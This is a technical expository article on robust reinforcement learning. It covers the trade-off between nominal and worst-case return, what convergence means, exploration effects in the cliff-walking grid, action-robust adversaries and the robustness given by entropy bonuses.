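# Robustness and optimality in reinforcement learning after training has converged

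## Policies, returns and what it means for training to converge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a number, called the reward, and observes the new state. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Training is usually done in a simulator because trial and error on a real machine is expensive and can be dangerous.

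Friction, mass, sensor noise and delays can all differ between a simulator and the real robot, as Panaganti and Kalathil (2021) point out in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, and these differences can badly hurt an agent that did well in simulation. Researchers therefore also train agents to withstand disturbances, but those agents often get less reward when there is no disturbance. Part of this tradeoff between robustness and optimality may only reflect unfinished training, and part may remain however long training runs. Separating the two parts requires exact definitions of return and of the losses in robustness and optimality. It also requires care with the word "converged", which has at least four meanings in the field.

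### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that move, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

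A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Its discounted return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\gamma^3R_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the move at step $t$, with steps counted from 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away contributes about 37% of its value to the return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for this $\gamma$.

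The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same expected sum when the agent starts in state $s$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected sum when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\cdots\,\middle|\,\text{start in }s\right],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

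An asterisk marks the best values that any policy can reach. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, here in the two-part form of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a Q^{*}(s,a),\qquad Q^{*}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')\right]$$

In words, the value of a state under the best behaviour is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions. Taking the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state gives a "greedy" policy that is optimal from every starting state.

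### Two returns and two gaps

Let $u$ stand for a possible disturbance: a change in the transition probabilities, in what the agent observes, or in the reward. Let $u_0$ stand for no disturbance, and write $J(\pi,u)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under $u$ with exploration noise (the random actions that an agent takes in order to learn) switched off. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is the collection of disturbances against which the policy has to hold up, with $u_0$ among them. Each policy then has two returns:

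$$J_0(\pi)=J(\pi,u_0)\ \text{ (nominal return)},\qquad J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)=\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,u)\ \text{ (worst-case return)}$$

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the same minimum under the name "robust return". A common way to picture it is as a game in which an adversary, also known as Nature, answers the choice of policy with the most harmful member of $\mathcal{U}$. Ordinary training aims at the optimal policy $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, which has the highest $J_0$. Robust training aims at the robust-optimal policy $\pi_{\text{rob}}$, which has the highest $J_{\mathcal{U}}$. Choosing one over the other has a cost on each side:

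$$\text{price of robustness}=J_0(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_0(\pi_{\text{rob}})$$

$$\text{cost of fragility}=J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi_{\text{rob}})-J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi_{\text{opt}})$$

Neither can be negative. The term "price of robustness" comes from operations research. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits it to Bertsimas and Sim and uses it in the same sense, to mean the performance that a robust design gives up in the nominal scenario.

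Several policies can share the highest nominal return and still differ in how fragile they are, so ties need a convention. In an example from Grand-Clément, action 1 leads from the start to a state $s_1$ and action 2 to a state $s_2$. In $s_1$, action 1 reaches the goal and action 2 a dead end; in $s_2$, the reverse is true. The policy "always action 1" reaches the goal through $s_1$ and is optimal, although it would take the wrong action in $s_2$, which it never visits. If a disturbance pushes the agent into $s_2$, this policy fails, while one that differs only in $s_2$ succeeds and has the same nominal return. Such fragility can be removed without losing nominal return, so it should not count as a trade-off. The convention is therefore to choose the optimal policy with the highest worst-case return and the robust-optimal policy with the highest nominal return. The two gaps are then both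 zero or both positive, since a robust-optimal policy that gives up no nominal return is itself optimal.

The price of robustness and the cost of fragility can differ greatly in size. Petrik (2019) works through a pest-control problem in the lecture slides *Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the size of a pest population, the actions are four pesticides or none, and the reward is crop yield minus pest damage and spraying costs. The adversary may shift the transition probabilities for each state and action by at most 0.05 in total. The optimal policy has a nominal return of $8,820 and a worst-case return of −$7,961, while the robust-optimal policy has a nominal return of $7,125 and a worst-case return of −$27. The price of robustness is therefore $1,695 and the cost of fragility is $7,934. If the adversary instead has a single budget of 0.05 for all the actions in a state, and must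 commit before seeing which action the agent takes, the robust-optimal policy changes. Its nominal return is then $7,306 and its worst-case return is $3,942, so the price falls to $1,514 and the cost rises to $11,903. Both gaps depend on the uncertainty set, so a figure for either is hard to interpret without it.

The proportions are reversed in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an earlier paper by Goyal and Grand-Clément, where the optimal policy has a nominal return of 100. Against the largest uncertainty set that lets the transitions vary separately in each state, its worst-case return is 85.46. The robust-optimal policy raises this only to 86.62, and its nominal return is 2.19 lower. Against a more restricted set, in which a few common factors drive all the deviations, both policies have a worst-case return of 90.04. The disturbance reduces the optimal policy's return by about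 a tenth, but no other policy would do better under it. A fall in return under disturbance is therefore not enough to show a trade-off; the policy has to be compared with the best policy for the disturbed case.

A fragile policy can also lose about as much return as the reward scale permits. Panaganti and Kalathil construct a problem with only two possible environments in which the optimal policy's worst-case return is at least $c/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the robust-optimal policy, for some positive constant $c$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no gap in return can grow faster than this as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

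A range of compromises usually lies between the two extremes. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor maximise the weighted sum $\lambda J_0(\pi)+(1-\lambda)J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)$ for every weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. For uncertain rewards, they compute the whole curve of policies that cannot improve one return without lowering the other. The width of this curve is the price of robustness, and its height is the cost of fragility.

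All of this concerns the best policies that exist, and training produces something else: a sequence. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates of ordinary training and $\rho_k$ the policy after $k$ updates of robust training. The tension persists at convergence when

$$J_0(\pi_k)-J_0(\rho_k)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{U}}(\rho_k)-J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi_k)$$

both stay above zero in the limit of large $k$. If both kinds of training succeed, the limits are the price of robustness and the cost of fragility. If one of them stalls, the limits can be larger or smaller than the true gaps, and even negative. A robustly trained agent that beats an ordinarily trained one on nominal return is proof that ordinary training missed the optimal policy.

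### Four meanings of convergence

**An exact algorithm reaches its fixed point.** When the transition probabilities are available, value iteration starts from any guess $V_0$ and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Each pass shrinks the largest error over all states by at least the factor $\gamma$:

$$\max_s|V^*(s)-V_k(s)|\le\gamma^k\max_s|V^*(s)-V_0(s)|$$

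At $\gamma=0.99$, value iteration takes at most about 460 passes to reduce the error a hundredfold. Policy iteration, a related method, stops after finitely many steps with an exactly optimal policy. Robust training has its own Bellman equation, which includes a minimum over the uncertainty set, and the same convergence argument applies for suitable sets. This is the strongest sense of "converge", but it is relative to the model that the algorithm works on. Panaganti and Kalathil run robust value iteration on transition probabilities estimated from samples. Their error bound has separate terms for iteration and estimation, and more passes shrink only the iteration term.

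If the learned $Q$ is close to the true $Q^*$, what this implies for the policy depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose every entry of the learned $Q$ is within $\epsilon$ of $Q^*$. Then the action with the highest learned value in a state has a true value at most $2\epsilon$ below that of the best action. Over all steps, these shortfalls reduce the return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in $Q$ can reduce the return by up to 2. A fixed point of the Bellman optimality update on the correct model is exactly $Q^*$, which gives an optimal policy.

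Average error over the states the agent visits is a much weaker measure, since it can be tiny while $Q$ is badly wrong in a state that matters. Grand-Clément gives an example where the estimated value of the starting state is correct, at 1/2, and the only error is in a state that the optimal policy never enters. That state's value is estimated as 1 but is actually 1/2. The error makes a detour through that state look as good as the best route, and a greedy policy that breaks the tie the wrong way earns 1/4.

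**The policy gradient is zero.** Many algorithms adjust the policy directly, following the gradient of the return, which is the direction that raises it fastest. They stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. An optimal policy is a stationary point because no small change can improve it, but a stationary point need not be optimal. The return is almost never a concave function of the policy, as Bhandari and Russo note in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), and classical theory guarantees only that such algorithms approach some stationary point.

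A problem with two consecutive decisions, again from Grand-Clément, shows the failure. The agent earns a reward only if it takes action 1 in both states. If it takes action 1 with probability $x$ in the starting state and $y$ in the next, the return is proportional to $xy$, and its partial derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are proportional to $y$ and $x$. Both derivatives are zero at $x=y=0$, so the gradient vanishes even though this policy has the lowest possible return.

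*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) shows that when a policy has a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal policy if the states the current policy visits adequately cover those that some optimal policy visits. This coverage condition fails in the two-decision problem because the policy at $x=y=0$ never reaches the second state. If half of all episodes started there, the derivative with respect to $y$ would be positive, so training would raise $y$, and $x$ would then rise too. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) finds that coverage is also needed when the objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

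**The learning curve is flat.** In practice "converged" mostly means that the plot of return against training time has stopped rising. Any policy that has stopped changing produces a flat curve, up to random variation, so each of the other three kinds of convergence leads to one once the agent acts on its result. But a flat curve implies very little about the other three. The agent stuck at $x=y=0$ has a flat curve at zero. A curve also flattens when the step size has shrunk to almost nothing, or when progress is too slow to see at the plot's scale. The plotted returns usually include the effects of exploration noise, so the curve's height is not the nominal return.

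A flat learning curve is even less informative about robustness. In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, the action the policy would take in $s_2$ can change from right to wrong without changing the nominal return. The worst-case return can keep rising or falling long after the learning curve has levelled off.

### Sources of a gap, and a small example

Ordinary and robust training can give different results for six reasons: the agent takes exploratory actions while it learns, data is scarce, the environment differs from the one used for training, observations are corrupted, neural network training has limits, and the reward function contains errors. Several of these can apply in the same experiment.

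We can illustrate several of them with one small decision problem. The agent chooses once between two options, and then the episode ends. The safe option always gives a reward of 8. The risky option gives 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is $0.9\times10=9$. In the notation above, there is a single state, with $Q^*(\text{safe})=8$ and $Q^*(\text{risky})=9$. The 9 already includes the one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. That chance is ordinary luck rather than a disturbance, and worst-case return does not refer to it.

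## Random actions: exploration, execution noise and entropy bonuses

An agent that starts with no information about the safe and the risky option has to try both to learn that the risky one is worth more. It has to keep trying them, because early bad luck can make the risky option look worthless. The simplest way to do this is the ε-greedy rule. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate, it picks at random among all actions. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, an agent with perfect estimates still takes the safe option 5% of the time and earns 8.95 on average instead of 9, a loss that disappears as soon as exploration is switched off.

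When one decision follows another, random actions can also change which policy the agent learns to prefer, and that preference remains after the random actions stop.

### Cliff walking

The standard illustration is cliff walking, a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. There is no discounting.

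The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. Without random actions this route is optimal, and the route along the top row, which takes 17 steps, has a return 4 lower.

Q-learning and SARSA are two algorithms that learn a table of action values $Q(s,a)$ from experience. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. Q-learning then makes the update

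$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\right]$$

and SARSA makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. The name SARSA lists the five quantities in the update: state, action, reward, state, action. As Jensen (2023) shows in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, the Q-learning update is the Bellman optimality equation with one observed transition in place of the average over all of them. The maximum in it stands for the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. SARSA's update uses the next action even when it was a random one. The usual terms for this difference are "off-policy" and "on-policy". In the definition that Rawat (2026) gives in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*,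 an on-policy method evaluates and improves the same policy that generates its data, while an off-policy method learns about one policy from data that another generated.

In the ten cells directly above the cliff, one of the four random moves goes over the edge, so each step there ends in a fall with probability $\varepsilon/4$. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, SARSA's values for these cells include the falls, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it learns a longer route higher up in the grid. Q-learning's values leave the falls out, so it learns the edge route and keeps falling throughout training. SARSA therefore earns more reward per episode during training, although Q-learning's policy has the higher nominal return.

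### The exploration rate at which the detour wins

A simplified model shows how little exploration is needed. Let the edge route have 13 steps, ten of which carry a fall probability of $\varepsilon/4$, and let the detour have 17 steps and no risk. A fall costs 100 and also wastes the steps already taken, 6.5 on average, so its total cost is about 106.5. For small $\varepsilon$ the expected cost of the edge route is

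$$13+10\times\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\times106.5\approx13+266\,\varepsilon$$

This reaches 17 at $\varepsilon=4/266$, or 1.5%.

The approximation ignores repeated falls. To include them, let $q=\varepsilon/4$ and let $f=(1-q)^{10}$ be the probability of getting past the cliff in one attempt. The exact expected cost in the simplified model is

$$C=1+\frac{1}{f}\left[2+100(1-f)+\frac{(1-q)(1-f)}{q}\right]$$

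The bracketed term is the expected cost of one attempt: two steps to reach the danger zone, the penalty times the probability of a fall, and the expected number of safe steps above the cliff. The agent needs $1/f$ attempts on average. The 1 in front is the final step down to the goal. Setting $C=17$ gives $\varepsilon=1.47\%$, close to the rough figure. At $\varepsilon=10\%$, the expected cost is 43.6 for the edge path and 17 for the detour.

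The model ignores random moves in harmless directions, which waste a few steps on either route, and random moves to the right from the starting cell, which send the agent into the cliff whichever route it intended to take. Counting all such moves in the full grid, to first order in $\varepsilon$, leaves the threshold at 1.5%. The model also ignores the route through the row in between, and this omission does matter. That route takes 15 steps, and the agent falls from it only after two downward slips. It starts to beat the edge route once the rate of random moves reaches about 0.8%, while the widest detour does so only at 1.5%.

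The threshold is similar in other versions of the grid. Jensen uses one with eight cliff cells, where a fall ends the episode and the goal gives a reward of 50. By the same calculation, a detour of four extra steps is worthwhile there once the exploration rate reaches about 1.4%. Small experiments of this kind commonly use exploration rates of 10%, far above any of these thresholds.

### Letting exploration fade

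Both algorithms reach the edge route if exploration fades in the right way. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call a way of choosing actions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it meets two conditions:

- the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often;
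- in the limit, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, with probability 1.

They prove that SARSA's table then converges to $Q^*$ and its behaviour to an optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, rewards with finite variance, and step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that $\gamma$ is below 1. The edge route in the cliff grid is still optimal when $\gamma$ is just below 1.

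Q-learning needs only the first condition, infinite exploration, for its table to converge, so it would find $Q^*$ even if the agent moved entirely at random. The second condition affects the agent's behavior, because the agent will keep stepping off the cliff as long as $\varepsilon$ stays at 10%.

One schedule that meets both conditions is $\varepsilon=c/n$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1, where $n$ is the number of visits to the current state so far. The rate falls to zero, but the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without bound, so the agent never stops exploring. A rate of $c/n^2$ would fall too fast. The sum of these rates is finite, so the agent would effectively stop exploring after a few tries.

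The guarantee applies only in the limit, and convergence can be very slow. With four actions and the $c/n$ schedule, a million visits to a state give any particular action fewer than four exploratory tries on average. An agent that settled on the detour early, while $\varepsilon$ was high, may keep taking it for a very long time. Its flat learning curve will not show that it formed this preference when it was exploring more.

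Singh and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, SARSA's values converge to the best that an agent can achieve while it continues to explore at that rate. Their example has three states and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, two actions in one state are worth 75.8 and 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, those values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action becomes the better one. They also note a reason to continue exploring, which is that the agent can still adapt if its surroundings change.

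### The best policy when exploration never stops

Many training runs never reduce exploration to zero. In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) observe that fixed exploration rates and fixed noise levels remain popular because they are simple, and that people usually choose decay schedules by trial and error. Shani et al. therefore treat finding the best policy under permanent exploration as a goal in itself.

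Their "exploration-conscious" criterion works as follows. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent acts according to $\pi$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ according to a fixed random policy $\pi_0$. The task is to find the $\pi$ for which this mixture has the highest return. Finding it amounts to solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the exploration has become part of the environment:

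$$r_\varepsilon(s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,r(s,a)+\varepsilon\,r^{\pi_0}(s),\qquad P_\varepsilon(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,P^{\pi_0}(s'\mid s)$$

Here $r^{\pi_0}$ and $P^{\pi_0}$ are the average reward and the transition probabilities when $\pi_0$ picks the action. Everything known about ordinary decision processes also applies here, including the result that some optimal policy is deterministic.

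The criterion has a cost in nominal return, and the analysis bounds it. Let $L$ be the most that an agent can lose by taking one action from $\pi_0$ and playing optimally afterwards. If the value estimates are off by at most $\delta$, the return of the learned mixture is below the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term grows with exploration and remains after training has converged. The second term comes from imperfect estimates and vanishes as they improve. In the cliff grid, $L$ is about 29 because a quarter of the random moves at the edge reduce the return by more than 100.

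Shani and colleagues also built a maze in which the first term is large. A narrow passage beside a cliff joins its two halves. The goal is on the far side, and a few cells on the near side give tiny rewards. At an exploration rate of $\varepsilon=0.3$, the best exploration-conscious policy never crosses, so it never reaches the goal. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 in the passage and leaving it at 0.3 elsewhere improved the results.

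Lowering the exploration rate by any amount, even to zero, provably improves a policy learned in this way unless $\pi_0$ was already optimal. The policy may still not be optimal afterward. Without random moves, the detour earns −17, which is more than it earned with them but still 4 less than the path along the edge.

For continuous actions with Gaussian noise, the guarantee fails, and reducing the noise can lower the return. For example, the reward might have two narrow peaks, at actions −1 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation above 1, it is best centred on 0, because the sampled actions then land on each peak some of the time. If the noise is then removed, the agent always takes action 0 and earns nothing.

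In experiments with neural networks, the researchers modified two standard algorithms, one for Atari games and one for simulated robots, and tested the finished policies with little or no exploration. One of the modified versions raised the test score from 9,049 to 12,846 in the game Riverraid and from 2,729 to 4,579 on a running robot called HalfCheetah. It brought no gain in Breakout or on a hopping robot. In theory, no policy can outscore an optimal one, so ordinary training had stopped short of the optimum where the modified version scored higher. The gains are therefore evidence about the training process and do not show how large the trade-off would be between fully trained policies.

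### Slips that belong to the environment

Random moves can also come from the environment instead of the agent. In an icy version of the cliff path, one move in ten goes in a random direction whatever the agent intends. The equations for $r_\varepsilon$ and $P_\varepsilon$ above describe this environment exactly, but the slips are now part of the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, so nominal return includes their effects. In the simplified model, the return is −43.6 along the edge and −17 along the detour, so the detour is optimal. Q-learning and SARSA both find it, and it stays optimal when exploration ends.

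Robustness and optimality don't conflict in this case, because the cautious policy also has the highest nominal return. The two would conflict only if the agent trained on dry ground and then had to walk on ice, or if the amount of ice were unknown. Seeing the agent take the long way round is therefore not enough to tell whether it is sacrificing performance for safety, since that depends on where the randomness comes from.

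### Slips chosen by an adversary

A random slip at the edge goes over the cliff one time in four, but an adversary who briefly takes over the controls would choose that direction every time. If the adversary takes over with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of falling at each of the ten dangerous cells is $p$ instead of $p/4$. The widest detour then becomes the better route once $p$ exceeds a little under 0.4%, a quarter of the previous threshold. At $p=10\%$, the edge path has an average return of about −210 in the simplified model, which still treats the detour as safe.

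Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, formally model this kind of interference as an action-robust decision process, which has two versions. In the first, an adversary takes over with probability $p$ and performs the worst possible action, which resembles a sudden push. In the second, which needs continuous actions, every executed action is $(1-p)$ times the agent's action plus $p$ times the adversary's. This resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight on a robot.

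The difference affects whether the best policy has to randomise. Under occasional takeovers, at least one robust-optimal policy never randomises, as in an ordinary decision process. The best policy may have to randomise when actions are blended, because an adversary who can predict the agent's action can prepare the perturbation that harms the agent most.

Takeovers also fit the general framework of uncertainty sets, since each way the adversary might use its share of control defines one possible environment. The researchers prove that a suitable training procedure converges to the robust-optimal value. More training therefore does not bring the agent back to the edge as long as $p$ stays fixed above the threshold. The converged robust policy takes the detour, which lowers its return on days without interference by the price of robustness (4 for the widest detour).

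In tests on simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues found that the robustly trained agents often did better than ordinary ones even without interference. They suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, which steers neural network training away from poor solutions. Here too, the ordinary agents that did worse had not reached the optimum.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, brought takeovers back to the cliff grid and measured both early learning and the converged stage. Their method changes one term of the Q-learning update. In place of the value of the best next action, it uses a weighted average of the best and the worst:

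$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\kappa)\max_b Q(s',b)+\kappa\min_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the assumed probability of an attack. The agent never has to experience an attack while it learns. The paper proves convergence in two cases. If $\kappa$ falls to zero during training, the table approaches the ordinary $Q^*$, and if $\kappa$ stays fixed, it approaches the robust values for that $\kappa$. The same study also changes SARSA in this way, using a variant called Expected SARSA that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes.

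The first experiment compared average returns over the first 100 episodes and over 100,000 episodes, in a deterministic grid, a grid with 10% random moves and a grid with 10% attacks. The robust methods had their largest advantage in the early phase, especially under attack. In the converged phase, they still beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as ordinary Expected SARSA. But these returns are hard to interpret as a trade-off because the exploration rate stayed at 0.1 throughout. In the deterministic grid, Q-learning scored low because exploratory moves made it fall, and its learned route would earn −13 without those falls.

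In a second, more informative experiment, the agents trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then faced attacks with probabilities from 0.1% to 20% per state. In the cliff grid, the robust methods were often no better than the SARSA variants because the grid has few routes. In another task, where two agents jointly steer one robot around puddles that each carry a penalty of 100, robust Q-learning did best at every attack rate.

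In the puddle task, ordinary Q-learning found a route of 6 steps. With $\kappa=0.01$, the robust version also took 6 steps but kept further away from the puddles. With $\kappa=0.1$, it took 8 steps, and the two extra steps remained after training had converged.

The robust methods still did better than the others in most cases when the assumed attack rate $\kappa$ was fixed at 0.1 and the true rate was anywhere between 2.5% and 20%.

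### Entropy bonuses

Some algorithms keep the agent's behaviour random by rewarding the randomness itself. The entropy of a set of action probabilities is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

A policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$, is zero when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when the agent chooses evenly among $n$ actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus of $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the reward at every step, where the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is often used to encourage exploration, because it keeps the agent from settling on one action too soon. It also makes the policy robust to a certain kind of change in the rewards.

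For a single decision the connection is an exact identity. Let an adversary add an amount $d(a)$ to the reward of each action, under the condition that $\sum_a\exp(-d(a)/\alpha)\le1$. Then

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+\alpha H(\pi)=\min_d\sum_a\pi(a)\left[r(a)+d(a)\right]$$

To see why, write $w(a)=\exp(-d(a)/\alpha)$. The numbers $w(a)$ are positive and sum to at most 1, and $d(a)=-\alpha\log w(a)$. The adversary changes the expected reward by $-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log w(a)$ and wants this to be as low as possible. Since $\log x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$,

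$$\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{w(a)}{\pi(a)}\le\sum_a\pi(a)\left[\frac{w(a)}{\pi(a)}-1\right]=\sum_a w(a)-1\le0$$

It follows that $-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log w(a)$ is never below $-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is $\alpha H(\pi)$. The adversary reaches this minimum by choosing $w=\pi$, that is, $d(a)=-\alpha\log\pi(a)$. (If $\pi$ gives some action zero probability, the adversary can only come arbitrarily close.)

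One feature of the identity looks odd. The condition forces every $d(a)$ to be zero or positive, so this adversary can only hand out bonuses, and the most harmful choice is to give the smallest bonuses to the actions the agent takes most often. Subtracting the constant $\alpha\log n$ from all the rewards gives a more natural picture and does not change which policy is best. The uncertainty set then includes the undisturbed rewards. The adversary can lower the reward of an action by at most $\alpha\log n$, and only if it raises the reward of another. In this form

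$$\text{worst-case return}=\text{nominal return}-\alpha\left[\log n-H(\pi)\right]$$

The agent's loss to the adversary ranges from zero, if it chooses all actions with equal probability, to $\alpha\log n$, if it always takes the same action.

The policy that maximises this worst-case return gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(r(a)/\alpha)$. In the example with the safe option worth 8 and the risky option worth 9, the robust-optimal agent with $\alpha=1$ takes the risky option with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Its nominal return is 8.73, which is 0.27 less than it would get by always taking the risky option. The adversary's best reply to this agent is to lower the risky option by 0.38 and raise the safe one by 0.62, so that the agent earns 8.62 whichever it takes. The adversary can reduce the return of an agent that always takes the risky option to 8.31, which is 0.31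 less than the robust-optimal agent's worst case.

Other values of $\alpha$ give the following figures:

| $\alpha$ | Probability of the risky option | Largest possible cut to one reward | Price of robustness | Cost of fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1.39 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.07 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |

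Many training runs reduce the entropy bonus over time by lowering $\alpha$, so that the final policy has a high nominal return. This also removes whatever robustness the bonus gave the policy. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the policy keeps both the lower nominal return and any robustness from the bonus, however long training continues.

### What holds for whole tasks

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the connection from single decisions to tasks with many steps. For changes in the reward, the expected return plus the entropy bonuses again equals the worst expected return over a set of reward functions, if the rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability. The adversary's changes are limited on average over the states and actions that the policy visits, so the adversary can concentrate them where the agent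 spends most of its time.

For changes in the transition probabilities the result is weaker. Entropy-regularised training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return, and only if it uses a different, more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a,s')=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H\left[s'\mid s,a\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The original reward has to be positive for the logarithm to exist. The last term requires information about the environment that the agent usually lacks, although it can be ignored where the environment is equally random everywhere. Because the result is a lower bound, the policy that maximises it need not be robust-optimal. The size of the set of tolerated changes grows with the policy's entropy, so a small coefficient gives little protection here too.

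An older result goes in the opposite direction, from a robust problem to an entropy-regularised one. According to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), for any collection of reward functions there is a single reward whose entropy-regularised optimum is robust-optimal for the whole collection. The proof takes a robust-optimal policy $\pi^*$ and sets the reward to $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Training on that reward with $\alpha=1$ gives back $\pi^*$. The construction has little practical use because finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

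Eysenbach and Levine tested the effect on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. For small shifts, agents with and without the entropy bonus succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, and at larger shifts both failed. In another task, the arm pushes a puck to a target. All agents did well when the puck was left undisturbed, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient still did well when the puck was knocked hard to the side on the way.

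In these tasks, the agent trained with the bonus seems to have become robust while giving up little reward, unlike in the example with two options. A plausible reason is that a robot can push a puck along many routes of nearly equal length, so an agent that spreads its choices over them loses almost no reward. When an obstacle blocks some of the routes, the others still work. The agent without the bonus had learned one route, and an obstacle on that route stopped it almost every time.

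The right amount of randomness also depends on where the agent is. In a navigation task, the agent trained with an entropy bonus moved almost deterministically past penalized regions and more randomly in open space. A policy trained without the bonus, with the same amount of noise added everywhere, also got around a new obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized regions.

### Switching the randomness off

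A simple way to test whether a policy is cautious because of the agent's own random actions is to switch them off and see whether the preferred policy changes. The first stage is to keep the learned values fixed and let the agent always take the action it prefers, which removes the reward lost directly to random actions. The second is to continue training while $\varepsilon$ or $\alpha$ falls to zero, slowly enough for the values to adjust, and then compare the preferred action in each state before and after.

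In the cliff grid at $\varepsilon=0.1$, Q-learning's return rises from about −44 to −13 in the first stage, and further training changes nothing. SARSA still takes the detour after the first stage and moves to the edge only in the second. On icy ground, the agent keeps taking the detour through both stages because it is the optimal route. An agent that trains against a fixed probability of attack also keeps taking it through both stages, but its route must also be compared with the edge when there are no attacks, where the detour has the lower return.

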